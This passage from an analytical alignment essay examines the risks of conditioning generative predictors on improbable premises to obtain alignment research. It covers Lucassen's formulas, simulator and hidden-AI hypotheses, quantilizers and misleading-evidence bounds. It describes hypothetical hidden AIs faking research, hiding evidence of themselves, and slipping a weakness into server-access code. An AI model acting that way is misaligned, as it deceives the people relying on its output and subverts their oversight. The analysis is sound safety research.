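
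His objection is convincing for forecasts that people will act on, such as the founder's. It is weaker when users want research, because they may want exactly what researchers would write in a world where nobody consulted the predictor.

### What an intervention needs

To impose an erasure, the predictor has to find the device in every hypothesis and set it to "erased". The universal prior provides no way to do this, because its hypotheses are computer programs that may have nothing in common except that they print symbols.

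An instruction to set the device to "erased" does not specify what the predictor should change in each program, because programs can represent the device differently or not at all. One program might simulate every particle on Earth, so that the device is an arrangement of atoms. Another might predict the records from statistical regularities without representing any devices. In a planted hypothesis, the program simulates a different universe, and the device may be a few numbers in the simulators' computer. The simulators might also have written "erased" into the data stream without simulating a device.

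The predictor could change the printed symbols, since every program has them, but this would not change the world the program simulates. In the altered record, the device would have erased the answer, but the people in the simulation would still read the answer and act on it. The program's later output would therefore describe a world in which the premise was false.

Designers could instead give every program an input where users write their premise. The weights would depend only on how well each program predicts its outputs, so the premise could not shift them. But a program has to learn what the input means. If nobody uses the input during training, a program that ignores it predicts just as well as one that responds correctly, and is probably shorter.

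More data of the same kind might not help. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* cites a general result that observations alone do not usually determine the effects of interventions, and that those effects do not usually determine counterfactuals. Researchers can still sometimes calculate upper and lower limits for the answer.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of two causal models that fit every possible measurement equally well. In the first model, an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds, and in the second the direction is reversed. If you impose a new value in pounds, the value in kilograms changes only in the second model.

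The design for a newer version of the Scientist AI deals with the missing variables by replacing arbitrary programs with causal models. Every hypothesis uses the same list of statements, written in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code, and has a true-or-false variable for each one. It also specifies each variable's causes and the rule that connects them. Every hypothesis therefore has a variable for a statement such as "the device erased the answer".

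The list also includes the answers the system releases. This is awkward because a question can refer to the answer to another question, which creates a new answer for further questions to refer to. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues build the list in layers, each adding the answers to all the questions the previous layers can express.

They require the predictor to treat a released answer as an intervention, so that the answer can change its forecasts of the future but not its beliefs about the past. They suggest teaching it this by including in its training statements in Pearl's do notation and toy situations in which a prediction affects what happens.

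The formal language does not yet include statements with the do notation, and in the 2026 paper Bengio and colleagues leave adding them to later work. Their requirement also covers only interventions on the system's own answers, so a user who wanted to impose a research programme or a past war would need a broader requirement. If the user supplies an ordinary premise instead, the probability is guaranteed to be well defined only when the premise and the training data can be true together.

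A variable with the right name could also mean different things in different hypotheses. In a planted hypothesis, "the device erased the answer" might refer to a device on a real planet or to an entry in the simulators' records. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect varied training data to tie each statement to its intended meaning, but they say this assumption needs testing.

Even a successful intervention leaves manipulated hypotheses with their starting share of the probability. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect that share to be small. A theory with a hidden agenda needs extra bits to describe the agenda, which lowers its prior probability. They also expect such a theory to predict real data less well, because a system with limited computing power would have to use some of it for long-term plans, leaving less for accurate predictions.

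Christiano's simulators would avoid the first two penalties, since they add nothing to a program's length and can copy the data exactly until they interfere. The limit on computing power is a more serious obstacle. Bengio and colleagues say that this threat needs more research. The 2026 paper also assumes, without proof, that mechanisms able to support a difficult and harmful plan make up only a small part of the space of causal models.

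## Choosing queries when improbability carries a risk

Nobody yet knows how to make a predictor treat every premise as an intervention, so users who want research from one mostly have to condition on observations. Conditioning on improbable observations is dangerous, but avoiding them is also risky, because people might then fail to solve alignment in time. James Lucassen, with guidance from Evan Hubinger, built a simple model in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* to compare the two risks.

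### A model with one kind of manipulator

Lucassen assumes a nearly ideal predictor that is as capable as its users need and whose only objective is to make each forecast accurate. Its hypotheses exclude the possibility that aliens are simulating its world, so planted hypotheses have no weight. The predictor also assumes that nobody will read the output of any copies of itself in the world it predicts, which rules out self-fulfilling forecasts.

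The remaining possibility is the hidden AI. Lucassen assumes it can foresee and meet any condition, an assumption Jermyn questioned. Users who read its output lose immediately. Lucassen calls a world without such an AI "natural".

He assumes that our world is natural, because otherwise the users have already lost, whatever they ask. The predictor's only evidence about the world is text, so it assigns some probability to a hidden AI even if none exists.

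Users who suspect that their predictor does consider simulators can still use his formulas if they add the planted hypotheses' share to the hidden AI's and assume that simulators could also meet any condition.

### When asking is better than acting

Suppose users have a plan that might solve alignment, such as a large research programme. They can carry it out in the real world, or they can simulate it by telling the predictor to assume that the plan worked and then copying the solution the plan's researchers wrote down.

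Let c be the chance that the plan works in a natural world, and n the chance that a simulation is natural if users set no conditions. Natural worlds in which the plan works start with a weight of nc. Worlds with a hidden AI start with a weight of 1 − n, and they all appear to meet the condition. The chance that the answer is natural is therefore

nc / (nc + 1 − n)

Lucassen counts every natural answer as a success, so he compares this with c, the chance of success if people carry out the plan themselves. Simulating is better when nc / (nc + 1 − n) > c. Dividing by c and rearranging gives

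n > 1 / (2 − c)

If n is 0.9, a plan with a 10% chance of working has about a 47% chance of success when simulated. The gain is large because the query discards the natural worlds in which the plan failed, whereas people in the real world get only one attempt. A plan with a 95% chance of working has only about a 90% chance when simulated, so carrying it out is better. If n is 0.5 or less, simulating is never better.

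In 2022 Lucassen thought n was probably high enough to favor simulating, unless somebody came up with a very good plan. He added that this would change if developers had to train on data recent enough to push n below 0.5.

The comparison favors simulation in one respect, because it assumes that a real solution always works when people use it. If natural answers led to success only half the time, the 47% would fall to about 24%, which is still better than 10%. But for a plan with a 70% chance of working, the figure would fall from 86% to 43%, and users would do better to carry out the plan.

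Some plans are suitable only for simulation. A plan that uses up everyone's chance to deploy a solution is useless in reality, but it may be excellent to simulate because the solution only has to be written down. However, users can bring back only text, so simulating a plan achieves little if the plan is valuable mainly because it produces a treaty or a generation of experienced researchers. Lucassen suggests that an instruction manual or a long interview might preserve some of that value.

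### The least probable query worth making

Lucassen also derives a limit for any query. Let m be the odds that a simulation without conditions is manipulated, s the odds of success by the best other strategy, and p the natural probability of the condition. After conditioning, the odds of manipulation are m/p, so the odds of a natural answer are p/m. Even if every natural answer guaranteed success, the query would be worthwhile only if p/m were greater than s. Users should therefore never condition on an event whose natural probability is less than

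m × s

Suppose m = 0.01 and s = 0.25, odds equivalent to a 20% chance of success by other means. The limit is then 0.0025. Conditioning on an event with that probability raises the odds of manipulation to 0.01/0.0025, or 4 to 1. The answer then has a 20% chance of being natural, the same as the other strategy's chance of success.

In this example, the probability floor derived earlier is 0.01, the point at which a manipulated answer becomes as likely as a true one. Lucassen's limit is lower because these users have poor alternatives and can reasonably accept an answer that is probably manipulated. If they had an 80% chance of success by other means, s would be 4 and the limit would rise to 0.04.

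If the other strategy is to carry out the same plan in the real world, s is c/(1 − c) and m is (1 − n)/n. The condition c > m × s then becomes n > 1/(2 − c) again.

Lucassen doesn't recommend getting close to the limit, which would take extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts. If the users in the example misjudged the condition's probability by a factor of ten, so that it was really 0.00025, their chance of a natural answer would be about 2%.

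The limit also determines when users should stop. They always have the alternative of running no more simulations and letting events take their course. Each successful simulation improves that alternative's prospects, which raises s and therefore the limit, until no further query is worth the risk.

### One query or two

Many plans have several steps, and users can simulate them in one query or in separate ones. Lucassen considers a plan with two independent steps, whose chances of success are x₁ and x₂. If users simulate both steps together, the chance of a natural answer is

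nx₁x₂ / (nx₁x₂ + 1 − n)

If they simulate the steps separately, both answers have to be natural, so the chance of success is

nx₁ / (nx₁ + 1 − n) × nx₂ / (nx₂ + 1 − n)

The table gives the chances of success when n is 0.9. The first plan has one easy step and one hard step, and the second has two hard steps.

| Approach | Steps of 0.9 and 0.1 | Two steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate both together | 45% | 8% |
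| Simulate each separately | 42% | 22% |
| Carry out the first, simulate the second | 43% | 5% |
| Simulate the first, carry out the second | 9% | 5% |
| Carry out both | 9% | 1% |

A second query gives the users another chance of encountering a hidden AI. A single longer query avoids this, but each added step lowers the weight of the natural worlds and leaves the weight of the manipulated worlds unchanged.

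The hard step alone gives a natural answer 47% of the time. Adding the easy step to the same query lowers this only to 45%, because the easy step is already likely. Simulating the easy step in a separate query gives a 42% chance that both answers are natural, since the extra query has an 11% chance of being manipulated. Adding a second hard step to the original query makes its condition ten times less probable and lowers the chance of a natural answer from 47% to 8%. Simulating the second hard step separately gives a 22% chance that both answers are natural, since each has a 47% chance.

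Some algebra turns this into a general rule. Simulating the steps together is better than simulating them separately when

x₁ + x₂ > 2 − 1/n

If n is 0.9, the right-hand side is about 0.89. The right-hand side never exceeds 1, so two independent steps that each have a better than even chance of success belong in one query, however improbable a hidden AI is.

Simulating both steps together is always better than simulating one and carrying out the other. Lucassen found this slightly strange, since it means users should ask the predictor for a full solution instead of combining half a solution from it with half of their own.

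The result changes if success at one step makes the other more likely. Suppose each of two hard steps has a 10% chance of success, but the second has a 50% chance once the first has succeeded. The chance that both succeed is then 5%, instead of the 1% it would be if they were independent. A single query has about a 31% chance of a natural answer, compared with a 22% chance that two separate queries both give natural answers.

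The two simulations may also not be independent from the users' point of view. The predictor draws each answer separately at random, but the users don't know what probability it assigns to a hidden AI being responsible for the kind of world they describe. If that probability is either close to 1 or close to 0, one natural answer is good evidence that the next will be natural too. With the strongest possible dependence, separate queries succeed about 47% of the time for both plans in the table, which makes them better than a single query even for the plan with an easy step.

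A hidden AI would want to prevent this. Lucassen points out that it could keep evidence of itself off the internet, so that the predictor stayed uncertain and each query carried a new risk. He thinks it is important to find out how far an AI could hide itself this way while still arranging events to meet the users' conditions.

### When time is the main danger

The two-step formulas treat each step's chance of success as fixed. But if the main danger is running out of time, a step that takes about two years is almost safe with ten years left and very risky with one.

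Lucassen gives a made-up forecast in which people solve alignment in 35 years on average and build human-level AI in 25, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. If the two dates are independent and normally distributed, the probability that alignment comes first is only 8%. Simulations that saved ten years of work would raise this to 50%, so they would be worth running even if they carried a risk of up to 84%. Saving another ten years would raise the probability to 92%, which would justify a further risk of up to 46%. Saving a third ten years would justify a further risk of only about 8%, because success would already be likely.

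The same forecast makes long simulations dangerous, since people in the predicted world may build a manipulative AI before they finish their research. Lucassen therefore suggests getting as much work as possible out of each simulation before that danger becomes serious.

### Short forecasts and worlds without AI

The simplest way to avoid a future AI is to ask about the near future, and this works best when the request is modest. Suppose the odds that a manipulative AI already exists are 1 to 1,000, and a new one has a 1% chance of appearing within a year. If users ask for whatever alignment researchers publish during that year, the risk of getting an AI's output is only about 1.1%. But if they require a complete solution within the year, and people have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one, there is less than a 1% chance that the answer was written by people.

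Hubinger and colleagues consider one problem with longer forecasts of the default future especially tricky. Such a forecast will probably contain misaligned AIs if they are likely to appear in the coming years, and if they are unlikely to appear, people would probably have been safe anyway. To reduce the overall danger, users have to make the predicted world safer than the real one.

They could do this by specifying events that delay AI, such as a sharp rise in the price of computing or a loss of interest in AI research. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a future nuclear war that enough alignment researchers survive. Even undesirable events would work, as long as they slow AI down a great deal and the predictor doesn't assign them too low a probability.

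The table uses invented figures to show the trade-off for a query that asks for a solution within ten years. The odds that a manipulative AI already exists are 1 to 1,000, and without a delay, there is a 30% chance that a new one appears. If none appears, researchers have a 10% chance of finding a solution. Either kind of AI can fake a solution, but only one that already exists can fake the delay.

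| Delay specified | Researchers wrote the answer | A new AI wrote it | An existing AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 81% | 0.3% |
| A 1 in 20 event that lowers the chance of a new AI to 2% | 71% | 14% | 14% |
| A 1 in 1,000 event that rules out a new AI | 9% | 0% | 91% |

The mild delay adds about 4 bits of improbability and is well worth using. The drastic one adds 10 bits and leaves users worse off than no delay. The same concern applies to other protective conditions. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) suggests describing the predicted researchers as people who doubt that they could be in a simulation, so that they don't act on the idea, but notes that this moves the predicted world even further from what the predictor expects.

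*Conditioning Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) describes the most ambitious delay. In its imagined history, humanity bans research on more capable machine learning in the year 2000, restricts chips with more than 10,000 transistors, and spends 2% of its income on alignment. These arrangements last 2,000 years. Researchers then publish a textbook, and others spend a century checking it before the predictor writes out the textbook's contents.

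This would give users far more research than a short forecast, but stability for that long is very improbable. If the institutions had an even chance of surviving each century, their chance of lasting 2,000 years would be about one in a million, and the ban would still have to come about first. Jermyn assumed a perfect predictor and warned that the plan would lose much of its appeal if the predictor handled strange conditions badly.

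A commenter on his post feared that an AI takeover would be the most likely explanation for such a history. Someone replied by asking why a takeover should be more likely than people happening to do something odd. The answer again depends on whether the AI could have foreseen the request.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest keeping AIs in the predicted world but specifying that all the major laboratories build them by a method that seems safer. Any AI that writes the answer is then more likely to be aligned. This makes the query less probable too, and users first have to know of a method that might work. If the predictor gives the method almost no chance of working, reports of its success will raise the probability it assigns to somebody being mistaken or lying. Hubinger and colleagues think the idea could be useful as a second line of defence.

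### Broad conditions

The exchange between Jermyn and Lucassen ended with the advice to use the least specific condition that achieves the goal. Lucassen still wanted users to think about specific mechanisms when they estimate a plan's chances.

Suppose the prior odds of a hidden AI manipulating the answer are 1 to 1,000, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that somebody solves alignment within the period. If users condition on a solution by anyone, the probability that the answer is manipulated is about 9%. If they condition on a solution by a named researcher, and fifty researchers are equally likely to find it, the condition's probability falls to 1 in 5,000. The probability of manipulation then rises to 83% if the AI is certain to provide the right name. An AI that had to guess among the fifty would gain nothing from the extra detail, so broad conditions help most when manipulators know the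 users well.

Jermyn shows how to broaden a condition step by step. He wanted to test whether Alice, an AI researcher in the predicted world, was only pretending to be helpful, so he looked for a situation that would give a hostile AI a reason to reveal itself.

Jermyn first imagined that all of humanity had promised to hand over its weapons and factories to any superhuman AI that came forward. This was so implausible that Alice might suspect a trap. In his second version, only one country makes the offer, in return for help destroying another. He deliberately gave no reason for the offer, because the predictor would fill in the most probable one. His third version says only that an AI has opportunities to gain resources by harming people. A predictor should assign this a much higher probability, but Jermyn admitted that the test would miss an AI patient enough to cause harm too subtly for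 anyone to notice.

A broad condition can also allow the wrong kind of answer. If the query says only that Alice is an excellent alignment researcher, she might just overrate herself. Jermyn would make this less likely by adding proofs of 132 known theorems, or a report that she has solved 47 open problems. The report is better evidence of her ability, but as Jermyn recognised, a hostile Alice could have deceived everyone who checked the solutions. Users could ask to see the proofs and check them with their own software, which would confirm her ability but not her intentions.

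Lucassen also sees a use for hindsight. Suppose researchers spend years on one approach, then learn that another would have worked and that their choice was more or less accidental. They could train a predictor on data from before the choice and tell it to assume they chose the other approach. This condition adds little improbability and is much more useful than one picked without hindsight.

### Many queries side by side

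If a problem divides into parts, users can run many short simulations and combine the results themselves. Hubinger and colleagues favor this approach because each query can stay above the probability floor. It produces more research but not a longer chain of thought by the same people, so it helps little if the problem has to be solved in sequence.

Running many simulations also gives a hidden AI many chances to manipulate an answer. If each run independently has a probability p of being manipulated, users can expect a manipulated answer after about 1/p runs. At a risk of 0.1% per run, a thousand runs have about a 63% chance of including at least one manipulated answer. If the predictor is instead certain whether the answers are manipulated, and the 0.1% reflects only the users' ignorance, the risk stays at 0.1% for any number of runs.

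Hubinger and colleagues suggest in a footnote that users could ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. If each run independently has a 5% risk of manipulation, at least two of three answers would be manipulated about 0.7% of the time. If the runs are perfectly correlated, the risk stays at 5%. Voting works better for short answers than for long essays, and it fails if a single manipulated answer can do harm, for example by attacking the computer running the predictor.

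Jermyn's cross-checks have a similar weakness. He proposed generating several alignment textbooks from slightly different histories and comparing them. Disagreements could expose ordinary mistakes, but if every history contains a hidden AI, those AIs might all write the same misleading book.

### Feeding answers back

Users who need a longer chain of research might put each answer into the next query, but this compounds the improbability, as described earlier.

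Suppose a year's worth of research has a 1 in 1,000 chance (about 10 bits) of appearing overnight, and the odds of a hidden AI start at 2^−30. Each query asks for a year of research and includes the answers to the earlier queries. The first query includes no earlier answers, so the odds stay at 2^−30. The second includes one year of research, which raises them to 2^−20. The third raises them to 2^−10, and the fourth makes them even. Four parallel queries would each leave the odds at 2^−30, because none would include another's answer. Lucassen lists how to string simulations together efficiently as an open question.

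If an ideal predictor continues its own text and users keep whatever it produces, the manipulated hypotheses' share of the probability stays the same on average, however long the answer is. The risk grows when users move text into a setting where it would be surprising, or when they discard some continuations and so condition on the ones they keep.

Real predictors may also detect their own writing in a long answer, so evidence that an AI wrote the answer can build up over a long chain of predicted reasoning.

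This matters for chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Hubinger and colleagues think that competitive use of a predictor will almost certainly need something like it. It divides a hard forecast into easier ones and raises the predicted probability that a good reasoner is writing the text. As in the chess example, that reasoner may well be an AI, so users also have to specify that the reasoner is human.

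But the best way for a person to divide up a problem may not suit the predictor, which has different strengths. Users could ask for a person with the predictor's strengths and weaknesses, but such a person would look a lot like an AI. They could also ask for a person breaking the problem down for an AI to solve. The reasoner would then probably be human, but the predicted world would contain AIs, which Hubinger and colleagues regard as a serious problem.

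Imitative amplification faces this problem more directly. A person answers questions with a model's help, developers train the model to imitate the person and model together, and the cycle repeats. As more of the training data comes from AI, the predictor becomes more likely to predict AI output. Hubinger and colleagues still think the scheme could conceivably work, because a predictor that forecasts the end result of the training may just reach that result sooner. But if it predicts the output of a hostile AI at any stage, that could corrupt all the later stages.

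A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, another post by Jermyn from 2022, suggested that users always ask for the work of a fairly good biologist but add the answers to the training data, so that what the predictor produces for "fairly good" would gradually improve. Jermyn thought this was at least better than asking for a superhuman biologist directly, but he still worried that a series of small improvements could lead from an average person to a dangerous AI.

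### Asking for less

Users can also ask for less. Hubinger and colleagues point out that asking for work beyond the predictor's abilities adds risk and gains nothing. If a predictor can't produce a full solution to alignment, asking for one makes it more likely to forecast an AI author but no more able to write the solution.

One proposed method is to list conditions from most to least probable, measure how much the answers improve further down the list, and stop when they no longer improve. This finds the point beyond which less probable conditions bring no further benefit. But answers might keep improving because the predictor has switched from forecasting people to forecasting an AI, so the method doesn't show that the conditions before that point are safe.

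Some training methods give users finer control. A decision transformer, for example, predicts an output's score before producing the output, so users can request a particular score instead of the highest one. But a careless user could just as easily request a score far above anything in the training data, which would be more dangerous than ordinary training for high scores.

Quantilizers involve the same trade-off between power and safety. A quantilizer ranks possible outputs by some measure of quality and picks one at random from the best fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as the things a careful person might do. An outcome with probability h in the trusted distribution then has probability at most h/q under the quantilizer. The same limit applies to a planted hypothesis's share after a query.

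*Quantilizers and Generative Models* applies the idea to predictors. With a single sample, a predictor is about as safe as the people it imitates and no more capable. If users draw many samples and keep the best, they might get the work a biologist would do on the best day of her life, but they are also more likely to get the work of an AI pretending to be a biologist. The method is also inefficient, because choosing the best of a thousand samples provides only about 10 bits of selection. A commenter thought the bigger problem was that the original distribution might be unsafe, which selecting less strongly can't fix.

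RyanCarey (2021) argued in *RyanCarey's Shortform* that a prompted language model has only a very weak guarantee of this kind, because its q is the probability that a person would have written the prompt. But a prompt can be improbable for harmless reasons. The page of ordinary text described earlier had a surprisal of 2,000 bits, which makes the guarantee worthless even though the page shifted no weight towards manipulated hypotheses. To judge the risk, users need to know how much more probable a prompt is under manipulated hypotheses than under the others.

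Hubinger and colleagues also consider first asking predicted researchers how best to query a predictor. People are more likely to make progress on that question than to solve alignment, so the query is less improbable, but users still need a reason to think that a person wrote the answer. They might also learn that the researchers found no safe way to use such a predictor for difficult work, and by then building it would have used up its developers' lead over competitors.

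## Whether keeping to ordinary inputs is a safeguard

Users who choose a premise have to estimate how improbable it is. They could avoid this by giving the predictor only real data as it arrives and reading its forecast of what comes next.

An input is on-distribution if it comes from the same process as the predictor's training data and the user did not choose it for its content. Suppose a port trains a predictor on its daily weather readings and then feeds in each new day's readings. All of these inputs are on-distribution, including the readings from a once-in-a-century storm. If an engineer enters the same readings on a calm day to find out what such a storm would do to the harbour, the input is not on-distribution.

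The predictor does the same calculation for a real storm as for an imaginary one, unless it can detect that somebody typed the numbers in. If simulators like to stage great storms, both inputs strengthen the planted hypothesis equally. Keeping to ordinary inputs makes strange inputs rare, since the real storm comes once in a century and an engineer could ask about one every afternoon, but it doesn't make the predictor respond to them more safely.

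### How often real data mislead

Real data sometimes favor a false hypothesis over the true one. Statisticians call this misleading evidence, and *A composite likelihood ratio approach to the analysis of correlated binary data* (2016) notes that there is a limit on how often it occurs.

Let T(x) be the probability of an observation x under the true hypothesis, and H(x) its probability under a rival, such as a planted hypothesis. The likelihood ratio in the rival's favor is H(x)/T(x). If the data really come from T, the average ratio is

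sum over x of T(x) × H(x)/T(x) = sum over x of H(x) ≤ 1

T(x) cancels, which leaves the rival's probabilities for all the observations that can actually occur. Those add up to at most 1.

The ratio is never negative, so an average of at most 1 limits how often it can be large. If it reached 100 more than one time in a hundred, those cases alone would bring the average above 1. For any number k,

P(ratio ≥ k) ≤ 1/k

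*Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) calls this the universal bound. It holds even if someone checks the ratio after every new observation and never stops. The ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and never gets a bet in his favor. If more than one in a hundred such gamblers reached $100, they could all plan to stop there, and together they would profit from bets that were never in their favor.

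If a planted hypothesis starts at odds of one to a million relative to the true hypothesis, it needs a likelihood ratio of a million to become equally probable. The chance that real data will ever provide this ratio is at most one in a million. On ordinary data, then, the starting odds are an upper limit on the chance that the planted hypothesis ever reaches even odds.

Misleading evidence is usually much rarer than the bound allows. *Likelihood Based Study Designs* gives a large-sample approximation in which the chance of a 32-fold ratio is at most about 0.4%, compared with a universal bound of 3.1%. But simulators can reach the full bound. With the device that erases one answer in a million, for example, they could stage an erasure in every copy. When the real device fires, the evidence then favors the planted hypothesis by a factor of a million. This happens one time in a million, exactly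 as often as the bound permits. The rest of the time, the planted hypothesis is refuted.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) shows that a prompt narrows a Bayesian predictor's distribution over tasks on average, but an atypical prompt can widen it. For example, if a predictor assigns 99% probability to the true hypothesis and 1% to its only rival, an observation 99 times as likely under the rival moves both to 50%. When the true hypothesis generates the data, the chance of such an observation is at most 1 in 99.

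### What selection changes

The proof averages over everything that could have happened, so it gives no assurance about an input that somebody picked. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) similarly advises experimenters to use the probability of misleading evidence when planning an experiment but not when judging a result they already have, because the likelihood ratio contains all the evidence about the hypotheses. A user with a one-in-a-billion premise likewise can't be reassured that billion-fold gains rarely occur in nature.

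The same proof covers the many cases between these extremes. Suppose a user's way of choosing inputs makes no input more than c times as common as it is in the real process. Each term in the average then grows by at most a factor of c, so the average ratio is at most c, and the chance of a k-fold gain is at most c/k.

| How the input arises | c | Limit on the chance of a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
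| A real day's readings, with no selection | 1 | 1 in a million |
| A random day from the stormiest 1% | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The strangest of 1,000 real days | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A fixed premise with a natural probability of 1 in a million | 1 million | no limit |

The third row shows that real data do not stay safe if users search them for something remarkable. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* describes the same problem for newspaper readers. As the world's population and its media grow, journalists can choose from more and more extreme events, and the strangest ones tend to come from unusual sources such as hoaxers, so the stories become less reliable evidence of what the world is like.

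Strange stories are less of a problem for a predictor trained on newspapers, because the journalists' selection is part of the process that produced its data. The true hypothesis already includes editors who like strange stories, so another strange story shifts little weight toward the simulator hypotheses. The problem returns when a user selects further in a way that the training process did not include.

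### Does conditioning always favor a malign AI?

A prior probability is an average of the probabilities after each possible observation, so if one observation raises the probability, another has to lower it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore can't be literally right that the probability of malign superintelligent AIs after conditioning should "always be higher than the prior probability".

Suppose a predictor assigns a 1% probability to a hidden AI. Such an AI would have a 50% chance of publishing a solution to alignment within the year, and people would have a 0.1% chance. Conditioning on a published solution raises the probability of the AI from 1% to 83%, while conditioning on no published solution lowers it to 0.5%. The second observation is far more likely, and weighting each change by the probability of its observation makes the two cancel exactly.

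In context, their claim is probably narrower. In the preceding sentence, they write that observations such as good alignment solutions that people are unlikely to produce should "generally" raise the probability. That is correct whenever a hidden AI is more likely than the rest of the world to produce the observation. Hubinger and colleagues also recommend conditions that make a powerful AI less likely, such as a disaster at the chip factories. This would be pointless if every condition made a powerful AI more likely.

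They conclude that people should expect to see predictions of malign superintelligences before they see a real one. This is plausible if users keep asking for work that people could hardly do. Someone who gives the predictor only ordinary data has much less reason to expect this, because if no such AI exists, ordinary data do not on average raise the probability the predictor assigns to one.

### Why a low probability is the wrong alarm

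For text, users can't enforce the safeguard with an alarm that rejects any input to which the predictor gives a very low probability. If each word has a surprisal of about 4 bits, a sequence of five words has a probability of about one in a million, so an alarm set at that level would reject almost every sentence.

A more tolerant alarm would miss the dangerous cases. The 500-word page described earlier has an expected surprisal of 2,000 bits. If the surprisal of single words has a standard deviation of 4 bits, and the words vary independently, the total for a page has a standard deviation of about 90 bits. Suppose one sentence on the page reports that someone has solved alignment, which adds 30 bits. That is only a third of a standard deviation, too little to notice in the total, but it is enough to multiply the odds of a planted hypothesis by a billion if the simulators expected that sentence.

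It would be better to keep the rest of the page fixed and compare the suspicious sentence with its alternatives. The user could ask how likely the page is to report a solution, and how likely it is to report another year of slow progress. The page's routine words then cancel out, and the 30 bits become visible. Hubinger and colleagues suggest in a footnote that users could find the predictor's own probability for a premise this way. They think it should work for future events but could be much more difficult for premises about a present that differs from the real one.

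Even this comparison can reassure users when it shouldn't, because the predictor's overall probability for a sentence includes whatever the manipulated hypotheses contribute.

The safeguard's main practical advantage is that users who didn't choose their input don't need to estimate its probability. They lose this advantage if they compose an input that only looks ordinary. A real invoice from yesterday is on-distribution, but a user who invents an invoice may choose a combination of supplier, price and date to which the predictor assigns a low probability. The predictor's probabilities are the ones that matter, even when users find an input quite plausible, as they did in the nuclear war example.

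### Ordinary questions with important answers

Keeping to ordinary inputs does not change the probability that the predictor initially assigns to manipulated hypotheses. This hardly matters if that probability is very small, as Bengio and colleagues expect, but if it is large, the predictor can give a manipulated answer to a question that contains nothing improbable.

Suppose a predictor has finished code for an AI company's engineers every evening for years, and has done it well. One evening, the unfinished file controls access to the company's servers. Simulators who want a way into those servers would copy the real data until that evening, then complete the file with code that has a hidden weakness. The true and planted hypotheses gave the same probability to every earlier file and to the unfinished one. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, and neither the years of good service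 nor the new input has changed the odds.

If the planted hypothesis has a share of one in a million, this evening's code has a one-in-a-million chance of coming from the simulators. A thousand equally important evenings would bring the total risk to about 0.1%. If the share is 10%, the risk is one in ten on the first important evening. If the engineers use the code, nobody finds out what they would have written themselves, so the predictor gets no evidence against the simulators.

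A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* expected attackers to wait like this, and suggested watching for disagreement between hypotheses instead of trusting a long record of good forecasts. If the correct and malicious hypotheses both have considerable weight, the system is confident when they agree and uncertain when they don't. It could then rely much less on its forecasts when it is uncertain.

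This seems a reasonable defence for short answers, such as whether a bridge will hold. It is harder to apply to code or essays, because even the true hypothesis spreads its probability over many things a person might write. A user who sees only the combined forecast can't tell whether its uncertainty comes from that spread or from hypotheses that differ in their predictions.

A predictor that knows more may also be easier to influence. Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, proposes the name "metacosmology" in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* for the study of which simple physical laws produce intelligent life, what such life would want and how many resources it would have. How much an AI knows about this determines how far potential simulators can influence it. Kosoy adds that people might use the same knowledge to build an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses,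 but warns that this could be very difficult in practice.

### When no hypothesis is exactly true

The universal bound assumes that one of the predictor's hypotheses describes the real process exactly, but real predictors have only approximations. In the earlier example about rain, simulators with the wrong frequency lost about 69 bits a year to the true hypothesis. But if the predictor's best account of the real world has the frequency wrong and the planted hypothesis has it right, the planted hypothesis gains about 69 bits a year from ordinary weather.

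Most of that gain would be harmless if the predictor also considered an honest account with the right frequency, which would gain just as much. The danger is greatest for a predictor that can describe simulators who reason well but has no accurate description of the world without them. Such a predictor can go wrong even on ordinary inputs.

### Quantilizers

People who want more than ordinary output could accept a limited amount of selection, which Jessica Taylor designed quantilizers to provide. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where she worked, gives her reason. If designers leave something out of a goal, an AI that maximises it can find a solution they would hate. For example, an AI told to make money on the stock market might do so even if it also causes a crash.

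A quantilizer, as described earlier, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution. Suppose a careful trader might adopt any of 10,000 plans, all equally likely, and q is 0.01. The quantilizer keeps the 100 best-scoring plans and chooses one of them. Each plan it keeps has gone from a probability of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and every other plan has dropped to zero. No plan has become more than 100 times as likely. For any kind of cost that is never negative,

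expected cost with the quantilizer ≤ expected cost under the trusted distribution / q

Suppose exactly one of the 10,000 plans causes a crash, which costs other people $500,000. The careful trader's expected damage is $50. The quantilizer's is at most $5,000, if the harmful plan is among the top 100. An AI that always takes the best-scoring plan might choose the harmful one every time and cause $500,000 in damage. The designers don't have to know which plan is harmful or why it scores well.

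The factor c in the table above is 1/q. Ordinary inputs have a q of 1. Selecting an input from the most useful 1% of real situations gives a q of 0.01, or about 6.6 bits of improbability, and multiplies the odds of a planted hypothesis by at most 100 on average.

The factor grows quickly if the system quantilizes repeatedly. Three choices, each with a q of 0.01, can multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by a million. The guarantee is much better if the quantilizer ranks complete plans and chooses once, because the factor then stays at 100 for the whole plan.

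The guarantee is also only as good as the trusted distribution. Suppose a predictor supplies that distribution and a planted hypothesis accounts for one millionth of it. Even if the simulators make their texts score very well, those texts can make up at most one in 10,000 of the top 1%. If the hypothesis starts with a share of 1%, their texts could fill the entire top 1%.

### Selecting answers instead of inputs

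Quantilizers select among outputs, so their danger can arise even if every input is ordinary. The most common method of this kind is best-of-N, in which a language model writes N answers and a scoring system picks the best. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unsafe answer, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is unsafe is at most one in 10,000, the same bound as for a quantilizer with a q of 0.01. But people who use best-of-N are tempted to raise N as computing gets cheaper, and the bound approaches 1 as N approaches a million.

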